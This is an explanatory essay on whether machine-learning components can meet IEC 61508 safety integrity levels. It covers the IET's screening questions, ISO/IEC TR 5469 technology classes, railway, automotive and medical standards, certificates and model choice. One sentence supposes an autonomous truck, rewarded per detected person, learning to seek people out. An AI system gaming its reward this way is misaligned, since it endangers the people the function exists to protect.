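# Questions for judging whether a type of machine-learning algorithm can deliver a required safety integrity level

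## Safety integrity levels and the origin of the screening questions

Functional safety is the part of a machine's or plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a relief valve has to open when pressure rises, and a level-crossing barrier has to come down before the train arrives. Ladkin (2008) explains in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that toxic paint on the barrier is a different kind of safety problem, because it has nothing to do with what the barrier does.

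Engineers who build protective equipment from electrical, electronic or programmable parts work to IEC 61508, an international standard from the late 1990s, or to one of the sector standards derived from it. Under IEC 61508, every safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest), which sets how rarely the function may fail and how rigorously its builders must work. According to Ladkin, Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system's risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", the test in English law.

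Machine learning fits poorly into this scheme because a model that learns from data behaves in ways that no engineer specified. In its short 2022 flyer *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body based in the UK, proposed questions for deciding whether an AI component could reach a required level. The questions cover the type of algorithm, whether anyone can explain its output, failure identification, and resilience. Evaluating the answers requires some knowledge of SIL requirements.

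### Safety functions and their levels

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of a specific hazardous event. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the standard, gives an example in a slide overview: to prevent pressure vessel X from rupturing, valve Y should open in two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do, and a risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it. In this example, the requirement is SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150.

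Ladkin finds the definition too narrow. An airbag does not return a crashing car to a safe state, since the car is wrecked either way, but it exists to reduce harm. He suggests treating it as an honorary safety function, which amounts to defining a safety function broadly as one whose purpose is to reduce a particular risk to a tolerable level.

Risk reduction is the ratio of how often an accident would happen without the safety function to how often it happens with it. In another of IEC's examples, an unprotected process would kill someone about once in ten years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 lowers the frequency to about once in 800 years, without making the accident less deadly.

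The standard uses two measures of failure, depending on how often the function has to act. For a function that has to act once a year or less ("low demand"), the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that stop the function from doing its job. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and the software company itemis reproduce the standard's bands in their reference material.

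| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Each step up in SIL cuts the permitted failures tenfold. In the hourly column, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. SIL 4 allows at most one in 100 million hours, which is more than eleven thousand years. Machine-learning results are usually given as accuracy per image or per reading, rather than as dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Converting them requires assumptions about how many readings make up a demand and which errors are dangerous.

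### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures come from wear and degradation, such as a relay contact welding shut or a capacitor drying out. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the failure rate across many relays may be predictable. According to IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, this predictability allows engineers to calculate with probabilities. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause, such as a wrong specification, a software error or a bad maintenance procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Replacing the part with an identical one doesn't prevent this, so someone has to change the design, the data or the procedure.

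In the 1970s designers concentrated on random hardware failures. IEC says SILs were introduced because systematic failures became more important as systems grew more complex, and cites a Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, in installation and commissioning in 6%, in later changes in 20%, and in operation and maintenance in 15%. So in nearly two thirds of the incidents the fault was present before the system entered service. The sample is small and covers only chemical plant and machinery, but the high share of specification faults matters for machine learning, where the specification is the weakest part.

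The errors of a learned component are systematic failures, although they can look like random ones. A trained network that no longer changes gives the same wrong answer to the same image every time, apart from small numerical effects. The errors occur irregularly because the images vary. A 1% error rate on a test set is not comparable to the failure rate of a relay, because it holds only for a particular mix of inputs and changes when the mix does.

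### What a component can earn

IEC describes a SIL as a property of a safety function, so the level applies to the whole chain of components that performs the function. In the example, the pressure function runs from a sensor through a controller to a valve. Schneider Electric tells its customers to add up the hourly dangerous failure rates along the chain and compare the sum with the maximum for the level. With illustrative rates of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the controller and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the valve, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is inside the SIL 3 band. If any part of the chain were a learned component, its dangerous failure rate would have to fit within what remains of the maximum after subtracting the other parts' rates.

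Besides passing on the sum, ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, requires the function to meet architectural constraints, meaning minimum levels of redundancy, and requires each element to have systematic capability. Systematic capability is a rating, from SC 1 to SC 4, of how confident one can be from an element's development that systematic failures will not cause a function of the matching SIL to fail, provided the installer follows the element's safety manual.

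This rating depends on how the element's makers built it. IEC 61508 has tables of techniques for specification, design, coding, testing and other stages, which grade how strongly each technique is recommended at each level. The recommendations become stronger as the level rises. The makers choose techniques, justify the choice and keep the records: a specification, design reviews, test results, and a trace from each requirement to the code that meets it. The assumption is that disciplined work leaves few enough mistakes in the software, and none of these steps measures how often it fails.

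In conversation, people blur the two ratings when they speak of "a SIL 3 sensor". One of the significant changes in the forthcoming third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is a clearer separation between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability. This separation affects how to read the IET's questions, because strictly no algorithm can deliver a SIL. An assessor can ask whether an element that contains the learned component can achieve the systematic capability the function needs, and whether the element's dangerous failures will stay within its share of the total.

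### Why learned behaviour fits badly

The IET explains the misfit in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), which it published after the flyer. In conventional assurance, engineers break a safety requirement down into increasingly detailed descriptions of behaviour until they reach code. At each stage they try to catch errors close to where they could arise. They cannot test everything, and they cannot prove that no errors remain except in fairly simple programs. The program's predictable behaviour across a known range of inputs compensates for these limits.

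Machine learning breaks that chain. In the pressure example, an engineer can trace the line of code that compares the reading with 2.6 bar back to the hazard that made it necessary. For a camera system that stops a press when a hand enters the danger zone, the developers state the goal, collect images and train a model. No single number in the trained model corresponds to "a gloved hand, half hidden by the workpiece", and if the training images contained no gloves, that omission may not be documented anywhere.

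Protective functions pose a further difficulty because they exist for states that operators never allow in normal use, so data from normal running contain few examples of those states. The IET suggests working indirectly, from constraints that the system must never breach. Simulated data can fill some of the gap, though only as well as the simulation represents the real process.

Conventional specifications are also incomplete, as the IET concedes with the example of a traffic light. "A vehicle shall not pass a red light" sounds unambiguous, but it doesn't cover a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. In a conventional system, an engineer can trace the surprising behaviour back to the requirement that caused it, whereas with a learned model it may be hard even to identify the missing case. More effort would not supply the missing detail, because people turn to machine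 learning for surroundings too varied to describe exhaustively. The IET observes that if they could define the exact behaviour for every situation, they should arguably write ordinary software instead.

Developers must therefore rely heavily on showing that the model responds correctly to a test set. The IET judges that this meets only a small part of what the standards require, and that testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the failure rates in the bands above. This judgement seems sound for the upper levels. For a SIL 1 function that operates on demand, where the limit is one failure in ten demands, it depends on how much representative testing a developer can do.

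### Three things that go by the name of algorithm

The IET defines an algorithm as a series of steps that can solve a problem, and applies the word to several things that are useful to distinguish.

The *training algorithm* is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model fits the data. It is ordinary software, and the IET accepts that engineers can assure a neural network's learning algorithm against conventional standards. The *model family* is the form the result will take, such as a decision tree or a neural network of a certain size. It limits what the model can learn and affects how easily people can understand the result. The *trained model* is one member of the family with its numbers set, and it is the part that runs and fails in service.

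Assurance of a training algorithm does not carry over to the model it produces. Even a flawless algorithm, if trained on pictures without gloves, may produce a model that misses gloved hands. The flyer's phrase "algorithm type" is best taken to mean the model family and the way it is trained, including whether learning happens once, before use, or continues in service. The IET regards learning in service as inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever it can affect safety, because those standards require an impact assessment and fresh verification and validation after any change, before the system returns to operation.

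### The flyer of 2022

The flyer, written by the IET's Engineering Safety Policy Panel, has a few sentences on each of ten "pillars", from data and security to human factors and maintenance. Under the sixth, "algorithmic behaviours", the IET claims that AI systems, unlike traditional software, have no defined model to interrogate, so nobody can verify their theoretical behaviour in the same way. It says some key questions can help determine whether AI can deliver the required integrity level.

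The first screening question is "Has an appropriate algorithm type been selected?" The second is "Is it possible to explain its output?" The last combines two questions: "Does it support failure identification and demonstrate resilience?"

The flyer contains no further explanation, and the wording of the questions leaves much open. "It" sometimes refers to a type of algorithm, which can be appropriate or not, and sometimes to a trained model, since only a trained model has an output. Two neural networks of the same design can differ in how far anyone can explain them and in how they cope with a dirty lens, so a single set of answers cannot cover the whole type. Failure identification could mean finding faults before use, noticing them during operation or reconstructing them after an accident. Resilience could mean resilience to a failed sensor, to unfamiliar inputs or to an attacker, and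 the question needs to specify which.

Taken literally, the opening claim is also too strong. Engineers can inspect a trained model, and they can read a small decision tree in full. But they lack a specification of the intended behaviour that is detailed enough to check the model against, even when the model is fully readable.

It is hard to say how much the panel expected of the questions. The IET's web notice, *Launch of our new report on artificial intelligence in safety related systems*, reduces the sixth pillar to the claim about the missing model and omits the questions. According to the flyer's fourth pillar, on verification and validation, current techniques do not yet give the same assurance as traditional ones. If that is right, a yes to all four questions cannot by itself establish a safety integrity level, but a no might still be informative, which is a reason to treat the questions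 as a screen.

### The fuller account of 2024

In the 2024 publication, the pillar became section 8, "Algorithmic behaviour". The IET begins that section with two challenges. The first is to demonstrate that the algorithm predictably implements the expected behaviour, and the second is to demonstrate that any hazardous situation that may arise from using it can be controlled. The second is easier to meet from outside the model, for instance with a fixed limit on the output.

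Three principles follow, called *understand*, *relate* and *show*, and the IET expects developers to work through them repeatedly. To understand is to establish what the system needs from the algorithm, whatever the means. To relate is to connect that need to how the algorithm will meet it. In conventional software, developers do this by breaking requirements down step by step, which the IET concedes may not be feasible for machine learning. To show is to argue that the implementation is appropriate, by justifying the development process and the choice of AI for the problem, and by verification and validation.

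The third principle is stated inconsistently. The body of the section says developers should demonstrate that they have minimised the probability of errors in the target domain, but the summary that follows says they should show that the system cannot execute any behaviour that might jeopardise safety. A SIL instead sets a band for the rate of dangerous failure. A developer could minimise the probability of errors and still miss that band, because the first version sets no upper limit. The second version is stricter than SIL 4, which tolerates a small rate of dangerous failure. To claim a level, a developer has to supply a maximum rate of dangerous failure, which neither version gives.

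The section ends with nine considerations, lettered (a) to (i). The IET does not link them to the 2022 questions, but most of them correspond to one or two of those questions.

| Consideration | What the developer should ensure or consider | Question it enlarges |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The algorithm suits the range of tasks ahead of it | Algorithm type |
| (b) | People can explain its general behaviour and relate it to real-world models and to safe behaviour; it cannot breach safety constraints | Explanation; the constraints bear on resilience |
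| (c) | People understand what a particular output should be and why it occurred | Explanation |
| (d) | The choice of algorithm helps in finding and analysing incidents, weaknesses and unexpected conditions; in such a condition the system goes to a safe state | Failure identification; the safe state bears on resilience |
| (e) | There is protection against over-fitting, data leakage, under-representation and adversarial examples | Resilience, and in part algorithm type |
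| (f) | The programming language supports the data | None |
| (g) | Software libraries are dependable, with known failures and recorded configurations | None |
| (h) | Development tools have sufficient pedigree and, where possible, qualification to adequate integrity levels | None |
| (i) | Measures give confidence in the model under failure and abnormal conditions, since its faults can be less visible than ordinary software faults | Resilience and failure identification |

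Explanation is expanded the most, with the flyer's one question about output split into the general behaviour of the model (b) and the reason for a single result (c). A developer may well be able to explain one without the other. Consideration (d) makes failure identification a criterion for choosing the algorithm, which is earlier than most projects would think of it.

The errors in (e) include over-fitting, which means that a model has fitted the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Over-fitting usually results from too little data for a very flexible model, although the publication's chapter on machine learning attributes it to too much data. Data leakage lets information from the test set into the training, which makes results look better than they are. Under-representation is a shortage of examples of some condition, and adversarial examples are inputs that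 someone has altered to cause a mistake.

Considerations (f), (g) and (h) would apply to any safety software, including learned components. They are part of the conventional work of establishing an element's systematic capability.

Neither document specifies how accurate a model must be, how good an explanation must be, or how to treat an answer of "partly". Section 8 mentions safety integrity levels only once, in (h), where they apply to the tools and not to the model. Elsewhere, the publication gives the failure bands as a single span, from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵ on demand and from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, and does not link positions in that span to answers to the questions. An assessor with the same four answers for a SIL 1 function and a SIL 3 function could not use either text to distinguish the two cases. The flyer's list is also explicitly incomplete ("not limited to"), and the IET wrote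 in 2024 that there was no generally agreed body of knowledge on what makes a process for assuring the safety of AI sufficient.

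## What functional safety standards allow

The IET's questions have no thresholds, so developers have to look to the standards for what each safety integrity level permits. The IET also asks developers to justify any use of AI against existing regulations and standards, even where they use techniques those standards do not recommend. In many industries the relevant standard is IEC 61508 or one derived from it, and the passage people cite against AI is a single row in a table.

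### The entry in IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. In its second edition (2010), row 5 of table A.2, on software architecture, grades "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" (NR) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reproduces the row. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in workplaces, notes that the grade is neutral at SIL 1.

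Some readers ignore the second half of the row's title. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats the row as a clear statement that AI is not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reaches the same conclusion.

The context supports a narrower reading. The rows just above and below cover ways for software to cope with faults by retrying an operation, degrading gracefully, or reconfiguring the system while it runs. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI as a very efficient support for forecasting and correcting faults, and for supervising and maintaining the system.

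Braband works for Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company, and Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, which certifies safety equipment. They argue that AI that reacts to faults in a control system would make the system unpredictable. They treat AI that does the system's ordinary job differently, because it is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. On this reading, row 5 does not apply to the camera model that stops a press when it detects a hand.

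The narrow reading fits the text better, but it helps developers less than they might hope. A technique graded "not recommended" is not prohibited. Under Annex A of part 3, a developer who uses one should explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. The objections behind the grade also have little to do with fault correction. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the concern is that AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test, and make it harder to show that the software meets its specification and is free from design faults. Those objections apply at least as strongly to a learned safety function.

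Such a function also has to satisfy the remaining tables, which are meant for software that someone programmed. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI research project, concludes that the tables are insufficient for AI and suggests adding development steps for particular kinds of AI and a list of measures for each SIL. These measures should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software at the same SIL. Assessors would then have something close to the thresholds that the IET's questions lack, but someone would first have to establish how effective each measure is.

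### Technology classes and usage levels

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC took a different approach in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that offers guidance but has no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In clause 6, ISO and IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. They then give an example scheme for sorting AI technologies on two scales.

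One scale is the technology class. To assign a class, a developer selects the properties the safety-related system needs, using existing standards and a list of AI-specific topics such as explainability, the complexity of the environment and resistance to malicious inputs. The developer then checks whether anyone knows how to achieve those properties.

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology.
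- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

A class therefore describes the state of assurance methods as much as the algorithm. The entry for class III includes the words "at the time of publication", so a technology can move to class II once someone finds suitable methods. TR 5469 puts simple models, such as linear functions whose parameters an engineer chose by hand, in class I. Some models with learned parameters can also be in class I, if engineers analyse and verify the parameters afterwards using validated engineering knowledge. Neural networks are often too complex to analyse and verify in this way.

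The other scale, the usage level, describes how directly the technology affects a safety function. The illustrative examples in the table below assume a press with a camera-based stop.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A model stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model reports that the camera lens may be dirty |
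| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes part of the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions by the function | An AI tool helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model controls the feeding of parts, so people reach into the press less often |
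| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of separation | A model on an isolated computer counts finished parts |

Deciding which level applies requires judgement. For level A2, ISO and IEC note that the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis. If the dirty-lens warning is the only protection against a blind camera, its failure matters far more than if it is one of several checks. Level C includes techniques that reduce risk further and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The feeding model would qualify only if the risk assessment had not already relied on people reaching in less often.

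Combining the scales gives three results. A developer can apply the concepts of existing standards to class I technology at every usage level, and to all three classes at level D, because safety at that level depends on the separation and not on the model. For class II at levels A1 to C, the table entry is always "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to assemble from existing risk-reduction concepts and the report's later clauses on AI properties, verification, control measures and processes. For class III at levels A1 to C, ISO and IEC know of no suitable set.

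A footnote to the example table in TR 5469 limits levels A1 to C to static, offline learning during development. Learning in service appears as a possibility only at level D, which agrees with the IET's view. The body of TR 5469 is slightly less strict, calling for very careful consideration before anyone uses adaptive systems at levels A to C. Both passages are guidance, but a developer who wanted the hand-detection model to keep learning on the factory floor would still have to argue against the example table as well as the change-control rules of IEC 61508.

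Neither scale includes the SIL. At level A1 with a class II model, a SIL 1 function and a SIL 4 function fall in the same cell, so any difference between them has to come from the requirements the developer assembles. The scheme identifies cases where no accepted route exists, such as a class III model at A1, but it is much less useful to a developer with a class II model who needs to know whether SIL 1 is realistic and SIL 2 is not.

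### One network, several classes

A component that contains AI has many elements, and TR 5469 allows each to have its own class. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are in class I because engineers can review them under IEC 61508-3 like any other code. The trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. Between the two are compilers, frameworks and the machine code that runs on the processor, some of which developers can handle with existing methods.

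An annex to TR 5469 considers how each technique in IEC 61508-3 applies to a learned component. Coding standards, strongly typed languages and restrictions on pointers apply to the libraries, but ISO and IEC consider them very difficult to apply to the model. Formal proof is possible for parts of the software but hardly possible for all of it. Probabilistic testing applies to learned components, provided the developer sets a target probability and systematically specifies a test set that includes cases of unintended behaviour.

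Structural coverage is an example of a technique that can be applied to a neural network but reveals little about its behaviour. The standard's tables include tests that execute every statement and every branch of the code, and a developer can measure this for the code that describes a network. However, processing a single image typically executes most of that code, whatever the image contains, so an assessor can learn almost nothing from full coverage about whether the model recognises gloved hands. According to the annex, adequate coverage of the input space can also be difficult to achieve.

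Traceability is also difficult, because a requirement to detect all pedestrians on the road is hard to break down into every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. The annex contrasts this with machinery protection, where existing standards define person detection through measurable steps that require a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a specified tolerance. Developers can apply that definition to any software, including AI. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how well engineers can define the task, and requirements are easier to trace for a narrowly defined detection function than for an open-ended one.

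Mixed classes let a team complete extensive conventional safety work on a component without addressing its main weakness. The libraries, compilers and processor may all be thoroughly documented while the evidence for the model's behaviour comes from a test set.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has been preparing a third edition to replace the one from 2010. It registered the final text of part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. After the vote, IEC still listed both parts as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, whose members help to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the third edition is published, the 2010 edition and its row 5 remain current.

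The draft scope of part 1 adopts the technology classes. Under this draft, the standard applies to class I software algorithms without further conditions, and to class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class.

The draft scope of part 3 is harder to interpret. IEC writes that the part "does apply" to class I, then mentions classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb. This could mean that part 3 covers all three classes, or it could be what remains of a sentence that set separate conditions for II and III. Covering class III outright would make little sense, because class III is defined by the absence of known methods. It would also conflict with part 1, and the draft requires engineers to use part 3 together with part 1. The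 wording in part 1 is therefore the safer guide to what IEC intended.

IEC's summaries of the final text do not settle the matter. The summary for part 1 lists a clarification of scope on "artificial intelligence", with "software technology class" in brackets, and references to external guidance. The summary for part 3 lists ten significant changes, none of which mentions AI. One concerns guidance on "data driven systems", but it appears alongside data configuration and limited-variability programming, so it probably refers to conventional software that engineers configure with data. The list also omits row 5, although ISO/IEC TR 5469 reported that the row was under review for future editions.

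If the draft wording of part 1 is kept, the main change will be that developers of class II components have a defined route to compliance, which depends on TS 22440. As a technical specification, TS 22440 can set requirements, which TR 5469 cannot. Part 3 of the specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, is to contain examples of application, and it was still at the committee stage when its comment period closed on 10 April 2026. If the third edition appears before the specification is complete, its coverage of class II will rely on requirements that are partly still in draft.

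### Limits in particular sectors

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, has the most explicit entry on machine learning. It is the European standard for railway software and replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657. Its table of architecture techniques lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" without mentioning fault correction, so the entry can't be read as covering only fault correction, as the one in IEC 61508 can. The entry is neutral for "basic integrity", the category below SIL 1. *AI in Railway Software*, a white paper from the company Critical Software, describes the table as prohibiting AI and machine learning as an element of software architecture at any SIL.

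CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, issued a draft amendment in April 2026 to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions. The draft, available in part through iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, adds no technical requirements. According to the draft, the table applies to the architecture of functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or the production of source code. The table therefore does not cover an engineer's use of a language model to draft test cases, but the rules on tools still apply.

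For functions in service, the draft is less absolute than Critical Software's description. According to the draft, if machine learning performed a function with a SIL, developers would need to build the software of the model and the training algorithm under the existing requirements, then supplement those requirements with measures for the learning process and the trained result. The draft also lists four challenges that neither existing techniques nor those under development can yet be relied on to solve.

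The first three problems are making the training data sufficiently complete and accurate, verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse, and checking that the model has learned the correct function. The fourth covers adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning. Together they imply that the measures needed for a SIL do not yet exist, which would put these models in class III under TR 5469.

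Current practice is consistent with this. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for functions that need higher SILs. It gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. It also argues that models with 80–99% accuracy are not accurate enough to meet the permitted hazard rates. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose without a conversion from accuracy to hourly rates.

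According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the standards for machinery and the process industry are as strict about AI as IEC 61508, and both IEC 60880 for nuclear plants and DO-178C for aircraft software ban it at high integrity levels. These claims date from 2022, and the first relies on the broad reading of row 5. Where a sector standard merely copies that row, the argument about fault correction applies there too.

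ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, did not mention AI, and people drew opposite conclusions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* treated the omission as permission, since a technique absent from the tables cannot be "not recommended". The blogger at Analog Devices thought developers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508, and was puzzled that carmakers appeared to use AI widely anyway. Neither position gave developers much guidance on what evidence to produce.

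ISO addressed the gap in late 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), developers must define the conditions in which an AI element can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. They must also manage the quality and origin of training data and provide evidence that the element behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. These are requirements for evidence and leave the choice of algorithm open. They add to ISO 26262, so developers must still meet that standard's automotive safety integrity levels for the surrounding system.

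The medical-device guidance ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 excludes large language models and generative AI from its scope, whatever the risk of the device. This does not ban their use, but manufacturers who use them cannot rely on the document to support a safety argument.

### What a certificate covers

Manufacturers often have an independent body assess a component against IEC 61508 so that customers can reuse it in their own systems. People sometimes call this safety certification, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction to the standard by the consultancy Gofore. Under the draft third edition, engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but doing so does not provide a final SIL statement for that part. A certificate can therefore support a claim about systematic capability, but not about a SIL.

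For AI components, it matters which element the assessor examined. A processor's certificate covers its hardware, and according to the draft's note on hardware, the processor may run algorithms of any class. A press builder could use a certified processor to run a hand-detection model for which no accepted assurance method exists. The certificate would still be valid, but it would not be evidence that the model detects hands.

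Certificates for tools and supporting software are similarly limited. TR 5469 contrasts TensorFlow, a framework that developers use for training, with TensorRT, which it describes as certified and which converts a trained model into a form that runs in service. Such a certificate could at most support the claim that the software converts and runs the model faithfully, including any errors the model makes. A certificate for a development process can show that a company has suitable procedures for collecting data and reviewing changes, but not how any one model performs.

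A certificate for the learned function itself would have to be much more specific. The assessor would need to identify the exact trained model, the operating conditions, the systematic capability claimed and any external protection the claim depends on, such as a fixed limit on the output. How informative a certificate is also depends on the safety argument behind it. In 2020, four years before TR 5469 appeared, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete safety argument published for any AI application.

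Retraining affects these certificates differently. If a manufacturer retrains the hand-detection model with images of gloves, the certificates for the processor and the conversion software can remain valid, because neither has changed. A certificate for the learned function, however, would no longer describe the model in use. TR 5469 advises developers to plan for this during development, with a protocol for model changes.

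## Is the algorithm type appropriate?

The standards leave most of the choice of model to the developer, who then has to defend it. The first of the IET's screening questions, "Has an appropriate algorithm type been selected?", treats this as one decision, but a type can be suitable in one respect and unsuitable in another. A network may recognise hands well and be impossible to check, for instance, or be easy to check and change whenever it meets new data. The question is easier to answer in five parts:

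1. Does the safety function need learning at all?
2. Does the type suit the task and the data?
3. Does the trained model stay fixed in service?
4. Can anyone check its behaviour over all its operating conditions?
5. Does it run in bounded time and memory?

The first part concerns the task rather than the type, and a developer should settle it before comparing models.

### Whether the function needs learning

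The IET remarks that exactly defined behaviour should arguably be implemented in ordinary software, and the pressure valve that opens at 2.6 bar is a clear example. A model trained to imitate that rule could at best reproduce it, and would probably add small errors near the threshold.

At the other extreme, nobody can write down how some phenomena behave. The IET gives the example of a novel combustion chamber, where adding enough instruments to observe the process would disturb it. With a learned model, engineers might be able to control behaviour they do not yet understand.

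Many functions lie between these cases, and only part of each one needs learning. In the press example, recognising a hand in an image is hard to define, but "if a hand is in the danger zone, stop the press" is a simple rule. Writing that rule as ordinary code leaves a smaller learned component to assess.

The answer also depends on which task the developer has in mind. Protecting the operator may not require learning, even if recognising hands does. A light curtain stops a press when anything interrupts a row of beams, without having to recognise hands. If a light curtain gives enough protection, the answer to the first part is no, even though the camera model is a reasonable way to recognise hands. That answer does not prove that a learned model would miss the required integrity level, but it removes the main reason for taking on the extra assurance work.

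The IET's "arguably" allows for exceptions. An exact definition may exist but be too large or too slow to use, as happened with the aircraft networks described below.

### Fit to the task and the data

According to the IET, no learning method is superior in general, because each application has its own data and prior knowledge. It advises choosing between three broad kinds of training according to how much people know beforehand.

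In supervised learning, people label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels. This suits well-understood problems, but the model inherits mistakes in the labels and gaps in the examples. If the training images show cars only from the side, the model will probably not recognise one from the front. In unsupervised learning, the model finds groupings in unlabelled data, and these can be the wrong ones. The IET repeats an anecdote about a model that was meant to identify fish but sorted the pictures by the fingers holding the fish.

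Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by reward and penalty over many attempts. An autonomous truck rewarded for each person it detects might learn to seek people out. The IET suggests reinforcement learning where developers know little about the domain beyond the behaviour they want. This advice is a concern for a safety function, because the less developers know about the domain, the less an assessor has to check the result against.

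Each model family also rests on assumptions about the data, and the IET expects developers to understand and justify them. In a linear model, a change in any input changes the output in proportion. If a motor's safe temperature rises with speed and then falls, a linear model cannot fit that curve, however many measurements the developer collects. A more flexible model can fit it but needs enough data at both ends to do so reliably.

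Cleaning the data can make an algorithm less suitable for its task. Developers often remove readings that look anomalous, which makes the remaining pattern easier to learn, but the IET warns that this can make a model less robust by eliminating rare conditions and traces of attacks. In a protective function, some of those readings may be the only records of the state the function is meant to detect.

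The most useful evidence for this question is a comparison of several algorithm types, including the simplest plausible one, on the same unseen data, with dangerous errors counted separately from harmless ones. A developer who has tested only one type can show that it works to some degree, but not that it was an appropriate choice.

### Fixed or changing in service

Offline (static) learning ends before the model enters service, whereas online (dynamic) learning continues to change the model's parameters during operation. Existing standards almost rule out online learning in a safety function at any SIL, because every change requires new verification.

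ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, adds that continued learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. For example, a press camera system that kept learning from every shift would be trained on many images without a hand in the danger zone and very few with one.

Online learning lets a model adapt to changing surroundings, whereas a model with fixed parameters performs worse as its inputs drift away from the training data, for example with the seasons. With offline learning, a manufacturer can still update the model by collecting a year of images in service, retraining, repeating the verification and then releasing the new version. The plant has to run on the old model in the meantime, which is a real drawback if conditions change quickly, though few protective functions should depend on a model that goes out of date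 within weeks.

A model with fixed parameters can still behave differently over time, which can be easy to miss. Some models adjust each reading by an average of recent ones, so the same reading can produce different outputs on different days. A language model's outputs can change after someone edits its instructions or the documents it uses. The developer has to treat this stored information as part of the input and include it in the operating conditions and the tests.

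### Bounded time and memory

The safety function fails if the model's answer is correct but late. In the earlier example, the valve has two seconds to open, and that limit has to cover the model's computing time and every other delay in the chain.

Many learned models have a predictable upper limit on their running time. A plain feed-forward network, in which data pass once from input to output, performs the same number of multiplications for every input. A decision tree performs at most as many comparisons as it has levels. Existing practice for real-time software covers most of the remaining work, such as preventing other programs from delaying the model by competing for the processor.

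Running time often varies because of the steps after the network. The object detector in the 2026 neural-network verification competition, described below, produces 845 candidate boxes per image, five for each of 169 cells. In a typical detector, ordinary software then discards weak and duplicate boxes, which takes longer when more of them look plausible. A developer can prevent long delays by limiting the number of boxes processed, but the detector might then miss the hand because the box containing it was left out. Text generation has a similar problem because the length of the answer varies.

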